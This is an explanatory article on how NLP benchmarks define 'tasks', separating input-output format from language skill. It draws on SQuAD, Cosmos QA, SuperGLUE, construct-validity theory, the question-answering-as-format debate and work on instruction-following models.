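# Benchmarks and Tasks in NLP Evaluation: Input-Output Format, Language Skill, and How the Two Get Confused

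## What a benchmark contains, and what "task" can refer to

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language, including translating it, summarizing it and answering questions about it. Researchers compare NLP systems mainly by using benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of problems with known answers and a rule for scoring, and its makers offer it as a measure of some *task*, such as question answering, machine translation or coreference resolution (working out which expressions in a text refer to the same thing). In this literature, "task" can refer to the format of the input and output, the language skill that a good answer should require, or both. It matters which meaning a writer intends when someone compares two scores.

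### From one item to a score

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduces the Stanford Question Answering Dataset with an example based on an English Wikipedia paragraph about precipitation. The paragraph defines precipitation as condensed water vapor that "falls under gravity", lists its main forms, and describes how droplets collide inside a cloud. The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the expected answer is one word copied from the paragraph, "gravity". *SQuAD* also sketches how a reader might answer the question, by finding the sentence about falling and then working out that "under" introduces a cause here and not a place.

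A single item measures very little, since a system might answer it correctly by luck or from prior knowledge. To build a benchmark from it, someone has to choose a text domain, a format and a metric, and collect a dataset.

For the domain, Rajpurkar and colleagues took the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles that ranked highest by PageRank, a measure of how heavily other pages link to a page. They drew 536 of these at random and discarded paragraphs under 500 characters, which left 23,215 paragraphs. For the dataset, they paid crowdworkers (people who do small jobs online) to write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight the answers, which produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. They used 80% of the articles for training systems, 10% for development and 10% for the final test.

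The format is span extraction. The system receives the paragraph and the question and must return a span, meaning an unbroken stretch of the paragraph. It gets no list of options to choose from. Part of the format's appeal was that span answers are easier to mark than free-text answers.

One of the metrics, F1, gives credit for partial overlap between the system's answer and a human one. Precision, *P*, is the share of the system's words that appear in the human answer. Recall, *R*, is the share of the human answer's words that appear in the system's answer. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). A system that returns "under gravity" where the human answer is "gravity" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2/3. Exact match, a stricter metric, scores the same answer 0.

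The reported score is the average F1 over all the test questions. In 2016, Rajpurkar and colleagues' best system scored 51.0%, compared with 20% for a simple word-matching baseline and 86.8% for people. Bowman and Dahl (2021) pointed out in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that the top systems on the dataset's second version had for some time scored above human annotators.

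Benchmark designers can make each of these choices differently. Huang, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) also built a reading comprehension benchmark, *Cosmos QA*, but they used people's everyday stories and asked about likely causes and what might have happened otherwise. The answers often do not appear in the text, so the benchmark uses multiple choice instead of span extraction.

| | SQuAD (2016) | Cosmos QA (2019) |
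|---|---|---|
| Text domain | English Wikipedia | Everyday personal narratives |
| Dataset | 107,785 questions | 35,600 questions |
| Format | Copy a span from the passage | Choose one of several answers |
| Metric | F1 on words | Accuracy |
| Best system at release | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| People | 86.8% | 94% |

Researchers broadly agree on these parts but attach the word "task" to different ones. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric that a research community has adopted for comparing methods, and uses "task" for the problem as the dataset specifies it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for large language models, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon". In its example, GSM8K, a set of grade-school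 mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning and the task is answering the word problems with a short free response. Many other writers would call mathematical reasoning itself the task.

### Format, skill, or both

*It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues, 2023) uses summarization to separate the format of a task from the language-related skill behind it. The term "format" comes from *Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?* (Gardner, Berant and colleagues, 2019), where it means a way of posing a problem to a machine. In extractive summarization, a system copies the most important spans out of a long text. In abstractive summarization, it may write new sentences. Given the weather paragraph, an extractive system might copy the phrase "any product of the condensation of atmospheric water vapor that falls under gravity", while an abstractive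 one might produce "Rain, snow and hail all begin as vapor that condenses and drops". The outputs differ in kind, but both are supposed to show the same skill, stating the main points of a long passage briefly.

Whether an extractive and an abstractive summarization benchmark represent one task or two depends on what "summarization" means. If it names a skill, there is one task, and both benchmarks are attempts to measure it. If it names a format, there are two, because copying text and composing it call for different outputs. Bowman and Dahl define a task as a skill shown in a particular format. Under that definition there are also two tasks, but we would expect them to be related.

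Benchmarks for the same task can be meant to test different skills. Subramonian and colleagues looked at two summarization datasets, XSum and CNN/Daily Mail, and listed the skills that the paper introducing each one claimed to test. Both papers mentioned language understanding. The XSum paper added generating novel language and handling varied domains, and the CNN/Daily Mail paper added using knowledge from outside the text. A system could plausibly have the skills on one list and lack some of those on the other.

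Published tables of benchmarks often mix senses of "task" in a single column. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) lists eight English datasets and gives each a "task". Four are labeled "QA", for question answering, and two are natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another). The other two are word sense disambiguation (telling which meaning of a word is in use) and coreference resolution. "Question answering" describes how the problem is presented to the system, while "word sense disambiguation" describes what the system must be able to do. One of the QA datasets, COPA, presents a sentence such as "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and two candidate causes. The table labels it question answering, but the text describes it as causal reasoning. The paper also lists coreference resolution among the "task formats" that SuperGLUE adds.

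None of this made SuperGLUE harder to use, because anyone running it had the data and the scoring rule. The label causes trouble later, when readers use it without the data. Rajpurkar and colleagues used clearer labels in their survey of earlier datasets, where most entries pair a skill or problem area with a format. They list their own dataset as "RC, spans in passage" and one made of children's stories as "RC, multiple choice", where "RC" means reading comprehension.

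Task names also vary in how specific they are. SQuAD can accurately be called a test of question answering, of reading comprehension, or of reading comprehension by span extraction. Cosmos QA fits the first two names but not the third, because it is multiple choice. "Question answering" also covers benchmarks that supply no passage, where part of the difficulty is searching a large collection of documents for the answer. "Multiple-choice reading comprehension" excludes those benchmarks. A broader name therefore covers more benchmarks, and they have less in common.

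### Benchmarks and benchmark suites

SuperGLUE is a benchmark suite, meaning several benchmarks that researchers report together, usually with one overall score. It combines eight benchmarks, and its predecessor, GLUE, combined nine. Wang and colleagues averaged the eight SuperGLUE results with equal weight, saying they had no fair criterion for weighting them otherwise.

An average over unlike parts can mislead. In July 2019 the best system on GLUE scored 88.4, above the human estimate of 87.1, but it beat the estimate for people on only four of the nine benchmarks. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) recorded that Microsoft's DeBERTa had reached 90.3 on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, against a human average of 89.8, but cautioned that this did not mean AI systems beat people on every component.

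The choice of components also affects how models rank. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) took the scores of about 55 models on the eight SuperGLUE benchmarks and recomputed the averages for different selections. Across the 70 possible selections of four benchmarks, six different models came first. For the top three or top five places, nearly 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed with one another. Which model appears better at "language understanding" therefore depends partly on which benchmarks the suite's makers included.

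Raji and colleagues object that the makers of such suites pick whatever datasets are available, when a test of general ability would need components chosen systematically or based on a theory of that ability. The selection process for SuperGLUE partly supports this objection. Wang and colleagues issued a public call, received about 30 proposals, and required that each one test understanding of English text. But they also dropped proposals because of licensing, complicated formats, or because existing systems already did too well on them. They kept MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, partly because its question-answer pairs fitted the interface of the other components better than span extraction would have. These are sensible reasons for maintaining a leaderboard, but they have little to do with which skills make up language understanding.

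### Constructs and validity

Psychologists met the same difficulty in testing people, and NLP researchers have borrowed their vocabulary. A *construct* is something researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from what they can observe. Reading comprehension is a construct because researchers must infer it from answers to questions about passages.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers say it measures. A quiz about a story has low construct validity as a test of reading comprehension if people can answer most of it without reading the story. The term goes back to a committee of the American Psychological Association, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, gave the classic account. They thought construct validity should settle questions such as whether a test of "interpretation of data" measures reading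 ability, quantitative reasoning, or just people's habits in filling in answers. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, stress that validity is always a matter of degree and has to be supported by critical reasoning. Bowman and Dahl say that no general method exists for proving that a benchmark faithfully measures an abstract task.

*Convergent validity* is agreement between different tests of the same construct. If a multiple-choice spelling test measures spelling, people who do well on it should also spell well when taking dictation. A test has *discriminant validity* if its scores are independent of constructs it is not meant to measure. A pronoun-resolution test lacks it if systems' scores correlate as strongly with the size of their vocabularies as with their results on other pronoun tests.

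Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a "trait-method unit", which combines a trait the tester cares about with a procedure that could equally well be used to measure other traits. If the trait is a skill and the method is a format, this is close to the combined sense of "task". Part of any score comes from the procedure, and a researcher can't tell how much from one test alone. Estimating it requires measuring at least two traits, using the same two or more methods for each.

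Campbell and Fiske illustrated the calculation with invented numbers. Two different traits correlate at .51 when measured by the same method, but at .22 when the second trait is measured by a different method. The traits are the same in both cases, so the drop indicates how much the shared method contributed to the correlation. The same reasoning applies to language systems, with correlations computed across models instead of people. If every test of commonsense and every test of coreference is multiple choice, a high correlation between them might come from related skills or from the shared format.

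Campbell and Fiske also gave a real example involving language. In 1936 the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined a test of "social intelligence" alongside one of "mental alertness". Each had subtests of memory, comprehension and vocabulary. The comprehension subtest of the social intelligence test correlated at .48 with the comprehension subtest of the other test, but at only .30 and .31 with the memory and vocabulary subtests of its own test. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data did not support social intelligence as a separate dimension. They then reversed the roles, treating comprehension as the trait and social content as the method, and found some evidence that comprehension was valid. They wrote that which part of a test counts as trait and which as method depends on the test builder's intent.

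Designers of current benchmarks face the same decision. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require structured output such as JSON, a data format whose strict punctuation can itself be hard for models. Producing valid JSON is a skill worth testing for someone building software on top of the model, but a misplaced bracket is a nuisance to someone testing medical knowledge. Of the articles reviewed, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena, the minimum needed to check convergent validity.

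Most reporting skips these distinctions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that AI researchers mostly present benchmark results as if they were model capabilities. The two reading comprehension scores in the table above, 51.0% on SQuAD and 68.4% on Cosmos QA, are not evidence that systems got better at reading between 2016 and 2019, though they may well have. The scores suggest improvement only when they are treated as measurements of one skill. The SQuAD score measures word overlap on spans copied from an encyclopedia, while the Cosmos QA score is the share of correct choices about the causes of events in personal stories.

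Running one system on both benchmarks would rule out differences between systems, but other sources of confusion would remain. If the system does well on SQuAD and badly on Cosmos QA, it may be poor at inference, poor at multiple choice, or unused to informal prose. Cronbach and Meehl warned in 1955 that when two tests that should agree do not, the result alone cannot show whether the fault lies in one test, in the other, or in the assumption that both measure a single construct.

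## Question answering as a format, not a task

SQuAD and Cosmos QA are both called question answering, but Gardner and colleagues think readers learn very little about either from the shared name. A question is just a type of sentence that can be used to ask anything. Their examples have little in common except the question mark: a simple sum, a question about the sentiment of a sentence, a request for the quickest way to a hospital, and "Who killed JFK?"

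Gardner and colleagues conclude that question answering is a format, as classification is. In earlier work on search, the name covered only factual questions that a person might put to a retrieval system. As systems improved, researchers started to phrase other problems as questions, and the name came to cover those too. By 2019 some researchers had tired of "yet another QA dataset", which Gardner and colleagues consider as misguided as tiring of yet another classification dataset. The format is loose, since the four questions above call for a number, a label, a set of directions and a name.

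### Replacing the questions with numbers

Gardner and colleagues still think some datasets deserve to be called question answering more than others. Their test is to replace each question in a dataset with an integer. If the problem stays essentially the same, the task doesn't require understanding the questions, and another format would usually suit it better.

Their extreme case is a dataset of positive and negative texts in which every text is paired with the question "What's the sentiment?" Because the question never changes, it could be replaced with a single integer or left out entirely. The task is classification, even though it is phrased as a question.

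In WikiReading, a system reads a Wikipedia page and predicts values for a structured database, such as a date of birth. Each type of value is a slot, and Gardner and colleagues call the task slot filling. Writing a question template for every slot would make the task look like question answering, but a system with enough training data will memorize which template goes with which slot, so the wording mostly helps people who read the examples. Writing several versions of each template changes little, because the system can also memorize which versions belong together.

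Two integers are enough to encode "When was [PERSON] born?", one for the template and one for the person, who changes from item to item. This too is therefore slot filling.

Gardner and colleagues accept CLEVR, a set of questions about images, as question answering, even though a program generated the questions from a complex grammar and they don't sound like natural speech. A question might ask how many cubes stand to the left of the large red sphere. One could replace each question with its own number, but a system would then have to learn every number separately. A system that learned what "left of" means could use it in new combinations and would need far fewer examples.

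Gardner et al. admit "a fuzzy line" between a template with several variables and a small grammar, so they ask whether assigning ids to the questions, with variables where necessary, would be a reasonable way to solve the problem. The answer presumably depends on the amount of training data. With a million examples, a model can do without the wording of a WikiReading template, but with three examples per slot, the wording might be the best clue available.

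The test checks for only one source of difficulty. Sentiment classification fails it but can still be hard, for instance when a reviewer is sarcastic.

### When asking questions is useful

Gardner and colleagues separate the question of what to call a dataset from whether to phrase it as questions. They see three good reasons to phrase it that way. The most obvious is that people put questions to search engines, databases and voice assistants, so data from those settings is already in question form and the format needs no further justification.

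Another reason is that questions are a cheap and flexible way to annotate text or test a system's understanding of it. Linguists have formal schemes for semantic role labeling, which marks who did what to whom in a sentence, but training people to apply them is expensive. For QA-SRL, crowdworkers instead wrote ordinary questions and answers about each sentence, which any native speaker can do. No formal scheme captures everything a reader might understand from a long passage, so questions are the natural way to test that understanding. Someone who wanted the information would just read the passage instead of asking these questions. Questions are also more practical than summaries because one passage supports many questions but usually gets a single summary, and short answers are easier to grade, although Gardner and colleagues note that restricting the answers can let systems use shortcuts.

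The last reason is transfer, the reuse on one dataset of what a system learned on another. Relation extraction is the problem of finding facts of a given type in a text, such as who illustrated a book. One team turned relation types into question templates so that a model trained on SQuAD could attempt relation extraction. Others got better results on non-question data by adding templates and borrowing a question answering architecture, with no pretraining. Gardner and colleagues suspect that a template such as "Where is CO2 created?" leads the model to look for places and for synonyms of "CO2", which an integer in place of the question could not do. They accept that wording that fails their test can still help a system learn, but they expect this to work only when the two problems are similar.

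"Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?" (Gardner et al., 2019) ranks question answering above natural language inference as a format. An inference item pairs a premise with a hypothesis and asks whether the premise supports it, contradicts it or leaves it open, which is easy to reword as a question with the answers yes, no and maybe. Turning questions into inference items is harder. "What causes precipitation to fall?" and its answer "gravity" make one true hypothesis, but a system also needs false ones to learn from, and people who invent false statements tend to leave clues that they are false. A one-word answer drawn from a whole passage also gives a learner more information than a choice among three labels. The paper recommends question answering for new datasets "in almost all cases", but the argument about learning applies only to datasets that use the wider range of answers,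 so it doesn't support rewording an inference dataset as yes/no/maybe questions.

### A narrower use of the name and a wider one

Some researchers would reserve the term "question answering" for questions that people would naturally ask. Gardner and colleagues attribute this view to the papers that introduced Natural Questions, which consists of queries typed into Google, and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions from the same kind of source. There is a good case for this view, because a high score on such data is some evidence of how useful a system would be, and people who do not know the answer cannot leak it into the question.

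Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2022), in *QA Dataset Explosion*, a survey of more than two hundred datasets, treat the same distinction as the most basic one in the field. They separate information-seeking questions, whose writers wanted to know the answer, from probing questions, whose writers already knew it. They also describe the drawbacks of using real questions in a benchmark. By one estimate, nearly half of Natural Questions are ambiguous, and search queries tend to need less complex reasoning because people do not expect a search engine to handle anything harder. Some questions could be of either type. "Which program at Notre Dame offers a Master of Education degree?" could come from a college applicant, but it is in SQuAD, where the writer had the answer on the page. The system receives the same words either way, so the writer's purpose can't change which skill a single item tests.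 It does affect which questions end up in a dataset, which is a reason to record it.

Others have gone the opposite way and cast everything as question answering. In *Ask Me Anything*, Kumar, Ondruska and colleagues (2015) wrote that most if not all language processing problems can be treated this way. Translation becomes "What is the translation into French?", and coreference resolution becomes "Who does 'their' refer to?". Their system, the dynamic memory network, took a text and a question and searched the text for relevant facts, in several passes if necessary. However, they trained it separately for each problem. The copy trained on sentiment handled only sentiment, so its question did not need to identify the task, and the integer-id objection seems to apply in full.

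This objection has less force against McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018). *The Natural Language Decathlon* converted ten public datasets, including SQuAD, into triplets of question, context and answer, and trained a single model on all ten. It treats the question as a description of the task. Earlier systems had the task built into their design, whereas a model that reads a description might manage a new task if its description resembles those seen in training.

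Gardner and colleagues cite results against this approach, saying that joint training usually did worse than training on each dataset alone. The table gives scores for the same architecture under three regimes. The metrics differ between rows, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| Dataset | Problem | Trained alone | Trained on all ten | All ten, after starting on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
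| SQuAD | Reading comprehension | 75.5 | 70.8 | 74.3 |
| IWSLT | English–German translation | 25.5 | 16.1 | 13.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Summarization | 24.0 | 23.9 | 24.6 |
| MNLI | Natural language inference | 72.8 | 70.5 | 69.2 |
| SST | Sentiment | 88.1 | 86.2 | 86.4 |
| QA-SRL | Semantic role labeling | 75.2 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| QA-ZRE | Relation extraction | 15.6 | 28.0 | 34.7 |
| WOZ | Restaurant-booking dialogue | 84.4 | 80.6 | 84.1 |
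| WikiSQL | Turning questions into database queries | 72.6 | 62.0 | 58.7 |
| MWSC | Pronoun resolution | 52.4 | 48.8 | 48.4 |

Seven of the ten scores are lower in the last column than in the first, and translation lost nearly half of its score. McCann and colleagues interpret the results more favorably, arguing that their joint model did about as well as the separate models on most datasets with no more parameters than any one of them. That is fair for sentiment or summarization but hard to defend for translation.

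The comparison is also weaker evidence about the format than Gardner and colleagues suggest. The models trained on a single dataset also received their data as questions, and one of them set a new record on WikiSQL. So the losses measure the effect of sharing one model among ten datasets. Gardner and colleagues would prefer a shared language layer with a separate output component for each problem. That may well work better, but this experiment did not test it.

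Two other results favor McCann and colleagues. Relation extraction improved most, and its test set contains only relation types absent from the training set. A model could not interpret a new integer assigned to a new relation, but a question about that relation contains words the model has seen before. McCann and colleagues also changed the labels in the sentiment question from "positive" and "negative" to "happy" and "angry" after training, and the score dropped only slightly because the model had learned to copy its answer from the question. The sentiment question fails the integer-id test on the original dataset, but its wording had some effect once the labels changed.

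### Sorting datasets by format and by skill

Rogers and colleagues turn the integer-id test into a scale. Classification is at one end, which they call "format", where the questions are easy to number. Template filling is in the middle. Open-ended questions are at the other end, which they call "task", where there are too many templates or variables to number. This is milder than the 2019 position that question answering is never a task, although Gardner co-wrote both papers. Rogers and colleagues also concede that some datasets reducible to a few dozen templates have been useful.

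Most of their survey sorts datasets by the format of the question, the answer and the evidence. If the evidence is the sentence "Einstein was born in 1879," the question might be a full sentence, a search query ("Which year Einstein born") or a cloze item, which is a statement with a gap to fill. The answer might be a span copied from the evidence, a choice between 1879 and 1880, a "no" to "Was Einstein born in 1880?", or free text. In other datasets, the evidence might be a whole document, a collection to search or a text that has to be combined with outside knowledge, or there might be none.

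Skills have a classification of their own, with five dimensions:

- inference, or drawing a conclusion from what is given;
- retrieval, or knowing where to look;
- interpreting the words and numbers in the input;
- modeling the world that the text describes, including times, places, causes and what people believe;
- combining several steps.

Each question can be placed on all of these dimensions, so the skills are not mutually exclusive categories. Rogers and colleagues warn against treating "extractive QA" as one problem, since datasets with span answers can require very different skills. Under this scheme, SQuAD and Cosmos QA differ in the form of both their evidence and their answers. A SQuAD passage is sufficient by itself, while a Cosmos QA story has to be supplemented with everyday knowledge.

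A question's format limits which skills it can test. Rogers and colleagues point out that span extraction is poorly suited to questions about an author's intentions or about anything the text leaves unstated.

A dataset's format is usually clear from a few items. Identifying the skills it tests takes judgment, and Rogers and colleagues found only two earlier studies that had compared skills across datasets, each based on 50 to 100 examples per dataset because the work needs experts. They also conclude that the skill a question requires depends on the whole dataset as well as the question. For example, if a multiple-choice question hinges on coreference but contains a word associated with the first option throughout the training data, a model can pick that option without knowing anything about coreference.

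### Models that work from instructions

The integer-id test assumes a system that learns from many examples and can therefore work out what "17" stands for. Researchers now often give a language model a written instruction and few or no examples, and "17" means nothing to such a model. If the test were taken literally, every benchmark would then count as requiring question understanding, even sentiment classification, and the test could no longer distinguish between benchmarks.

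Models need to be told which task to perform. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared full instructions with minimal prompts that had no instruction and, for the classification datasets, no list of labels. When the models had to write out their answers, the minimal prompts often failed to beat random guessing. Given only a movie review, a model might continue the review instead of classifying it. Adding two examples per label recovered much, but not all, of the loss.

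In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) measure what an instruction contributes by counting how many worked examples a predictor would need, in place of a description, to reach the same error. Their tasks are linear regressions, in which the predictor has to infer a hidden list of numbers. With five hidden numbers, a precise and fully reliable description is worth about 106 examples to an ideal predictor that has seen none, and about 103 to one that has seen a hundred. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the description belongs to another task, it is worth fewer than five examples to an ideal predictor that has seen none. Pretrained language models that answered without reasoning benefited much less from very precise descriptions than the ideal predictor did, but most came close to it when they could reason.

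Regression is very different from reading, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests why the integer-id test worked when it did. McCann and colleagues' sentiment dataset has 6,920 training examples, so if the question helps as much as a hundred more, removing it would barely affect performance. A model with no training examples has only the question to indicate what the task is.

Some findings conflict with this. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, found that models learned natural language inference as fast from irrelevant or misleading prompts as from sensible ones. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for the highest-scoring system prompts that had no connection to the benchmark. For mathematics, they banned words such as "equation" and "calculate". On a model with 27 billion parameters,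 a single unrelated prompt used for all seven benchmarks averaged 73.3%, compared with 60.1% for the best standard general-purpose prompt and 68.0% for prompts tuned to each benchmark. On the smallest model, the unrelated prompt scored slightly lower than the best standard prompt.

Using one prompt for mathematics, medicine and murder mysteries is almost like giving every benchmark the same integer. But each item in those benchmarks still contained its own question, which the prompts told the model to answer, whereas a movie review contains no question. That difference probably explains why the model could do without a task description in one study but not in the other, though neither team tested it.

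A model that needs an instruction may still not be following its details. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, asked models of the Qwen3.5 family for the sentiment of a text and then, in a separate prompt, for the opposite sentiment. Among the items a model had answered correctly the first time, they counted how often it gave the true sentiment again when told to reverse it. The smallest model did so on 94–98% of those items, depending on the dataset, and the largest on 2–9%. The smallest model therefore seems to treat the whole instruction much like an integer id for "sentiment", while the largest seems to respond to its meaning. The change with size is uneven. A middle-sized model failed to reverse its answers 57% of the time on financial news, with a standard deviation of 47 points across three wordings of the same request.

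This is also a fairly easy test. A system trained on enough examples could memorize "true sentiment" as 1 and "opposite sentiment" as 2, so by the 2019 standard even the large model has not shown much understanding of questions.

The nearest thing to a literal id comes from an experiment by Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* They gave models instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city" and recorded the output of the attention heads, the internal components that did most to produce correct answers. They combined these outputs into a single list of numbers, then gave the model a query without the instruction and added the list to its internal activity. Accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. A fixed code can therefore stand in for an instruction to some extent, though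 someone has to extract it from a model that has already read one. The models also used mostly different attention heads for instructions and worked examples, with only 4 to 7 of the top 20 in common. Benchmark scores obtained with instructions and with examples may therefore reflect partly different processes.

The test can still be used if it is applied only to the wording that changes from item to item. A sentiment benchmark gives the same instruction with every review. A model that misreads the instruction will do badly on every item, and for a model that understands it, the differences between items come from the reviews. In SQuAD, each item has a new question that the model has to understand. Under this version of the test, SQuAD still tests question understanding and a sentiment benchmark still does not. This version is an inference, and none of these papers proposes it.

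The wording of a fixed instruction can still change the overall score considerably. On multiple-choice datasets, Pecher and colleagues found that accuracy varied by 20–30% across ten minimal prompts, but by only 2–3% across ten full instructions. A ten-point gap between two models on such a dataset is hard to interpret unless both received the same well-specified prompt.

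## Defining a task by its inputs and outputs, or by a skill shown in a format

If question answering is only a format, as Gardner and colleagues hold, then something else must determine whether two benchmarks test the same task. Two papers soon offered definitions. Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, defines a task by its inputs and outputs, and treats the claim that the task requires a particular skill as separate and possibly false. Bowman and Dahl define a task by both the skill and the format.

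### A mapping with a description

Schlangen defines a language task as a mapping from a set of inputs to a set of outputs, where at least one of the two sets contains natural language. Translation maps sentences in one language to sentences in another, and image captioning maps pictures to sentences. In an earlier paper, *Language Tasks and Language Games* (2019), Schlangen writes a task as (S, A, L, D_T), where S is the set of inputs, A is the set of outputs, L is the function that assigns an output to each input, and D_T is a description that L has to fit.

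Nobody can write out L in full, because the number of sentences to translate is unlimited. People instead specify it with an intensional or an extensional description. An *intensional* description explains in words how the output relates to the input, using notions such as "translation" or "is true of" that it does not define. An *extensional* description is a dataset of examples in which every pair (x, y) is supposed to satisfy y = L(x). To produce examples that fit the verbal description, someone also has to write instructions for annotators. If the description is "classification of entailment relations between sentence pairs", the instruction might be to mark whether sentence B could normally describe any situation that sentence A describes well.

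Because a dataset's examples may not match the task description, Schlangen (2021) separates two checks. *Verifying* a dataset means checking that each input-output pair is correct under the description. *Validating* it means arguing that the pairs together represent the description well. His example is a dataset of only giraffe pictures with accurate captions. Every pair passes verification, but the dataset represents image description poorly, though it may represent "giraffe image description" well. In the slides for his conference talk, Schlangen defined captioning as covering images "of any kind", and a dataset of only giraffe pictures doesn't represent that range.

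Verification has standard methods, such as measuring how often annotators agree, but it only works if the description is clear. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people can disagree about entailment without any of them making a mistake. They estimated, as Bowman and Dahl report, that 20% of the items across several entailment datasets are significantly ambiguous. Those items may have no single correct y to verify.

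Schlangen also sorts tasks by what makes them worth doing. A *product task*, such as translation or search, is directly useful to consumers. An *annotation task* produces an object that linguistic theory defines, such as a diagram of a sentence's grammar. The value of a *benchmark task* depends on how well it tests one ability alone and how well it separates learners by that ability. One Cosmos QA item is about why a blogger decided to clean out the kitchen cupboards. Few people would pay for a system that picks the right reason from four options, so any value the item has comes from the skill it tests.

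### From the task to the skill

Papers that introduce benchmarks usually rely on an argument that they don't spell out. Schlangen reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. To be good at a task T, an agent must have a certain set of capabilities, C_T.
2. Competent language users have these capabilities too, and use them in using language. If C_L is the set of all their language capabilities, then C_T ⊆ C_L, meaning that everything in C_T is also in C_L.
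3. Someone who builds a model that does T has therefore modeled part of C_L.
4. The ultimate goal is to model competent language use, so this is progress toward the goal.

By this argument, any task with an interesting C_T is a good task. The paper that introduced the first large dataset for visual question answering, in which a system answers questions about a picture, justified the task this way, listing object detection, activity recognition and commonsense reasoning among the capabilities it needs.

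The first step has to be both true and informative. "Task T involves the capability to do task T" is true of every task, so it gives no reason to choose one task over another. "Task T involves the capability to compute the syntactic structure of a sentence" could be false, so a researcher can look for evidence against it. Schlangen takes this standard from the philosopher Karl Popper. Meeting it requires terms from linguistics or psychology. He observes that benchmark papers borrow such terms, but usually without the theory that gives them meaning.

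*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) finds that researchers who measure the capabilities of language models still largely ignore the standards of psychological testing. It proposes using a nomological network, which specifies how measurements of one construct should correlate with measurements of others. A claim that a benchmark measures "reasoning" could then fail if the benchmark's scores did not correlate with other scores as the network predicts.

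Schlangen adds two questions about how much of a capability a task covers. *Separability* is whether a researcher can model the capability for this task without harming the rest of language competence. *Exhaustivity* is whether the task brings out every part of the capability. If a pronoun task were exhaustive for coreference, a coreference model built for it would work in any other task that needs coreference. Otherwise, the researcher has modeled only the coreference that one task requires.

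The last condition is transfer. For a result to count as progress on language, a model trained on one dataset should also do well on a second that exemplifies the same task but was collected differently. When Schlangen was writing, researchers normally trained and tested a model on different parts of the same benchmark. His preprint compares this to a school that raises its test scores by preparing pupils for the particular test. A good score under this practice indicates that an algorithm can learn something from the dataset.

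Huang and colleagues ran a small test of this kind by training BERT, a language model from 2018, on other multiple-choice datasets and testing it on Cosmos QA without further training. After training on RACE, a reading comprehension dataset taken from examinations, BERT scored 42.5%. After training on SWAG, a commonsense dataset, it scored 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. BERT trained on Cosmos QA itself scored 67.1%, and training on SWAG first raised this only to 68.9%. Huang and colleagues estimate that 93.8% of their questions need commonsense, so the SWAG results count against the idea that both datasets test one transferable skill. The two may call for different kinds of commonsense, or the model may have mostly learned patterns specific to SWAG.

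In *Data and its (dis)contents*, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) extend Schlangen's definitions to machine learning in general. They consider a direct use as good a reason for a benchmark as a capability, provided that the task matches the use and the data represent what the system would meet in production. If the reason is a capability, they require that people can define it outside the task and that it transfers to other tasks.

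*LLMs as Function Approximators* (Schlangen, 2024) further adjusts this account for models that follow written instructions. In 2020 a task's description mostly guided the people who built the dataset, but now it is also part of the model's input. A prompt can contain an intensional description ("translate English to French"), an extensional one (a few worked examples) and the item to process. Together the descriptions pick out one of the many functions a general model can approximate, and that function may not be the one the prompt's author intended. A low score can therefore mean that the model did the intended task badly or that it did a different task well.

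### Success without the crucial input

A researcher can challenge the first step of the argument by withholding something that the skill should need. Schlangen imagines a dataset of yes/no questions about pictures in which the answer is yes only when the question mentions giraffes, and always yes when it does. A model could score perfectly by checking for giraffe words, without using the pictures. The first large visual question answering dataset had a similar problem. Models did competitively without the images, and another team then built a less biased dataset for the same task.

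Schlangen limits the conclusion in two ways. First, the failure is direct evidence against the dataset but only indirect evidence against the task, since better data might restore the link between the task and the skill. Second, the conclusion applies only to machines. People may still need the skill to do the task, because they could not pick up the statistical patterns that the model used.

The problem is still common. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran four leading models on six image and video benchmarks, with and without the visual input. On average the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without it. Part of this is chance, since a model that scores 80% on four-option questions would keep 31% of its score by guessing, and on yes/no questions it would keep over 60%. Their result on a chest X-ray benchmark is harder to explain by chance. They trained a small text-only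 model on the benchmark's questions, with the images removed, and it beat both the leading multimodal models and radiologists on held-out questions. The base model was a year older than the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the answers before this training.

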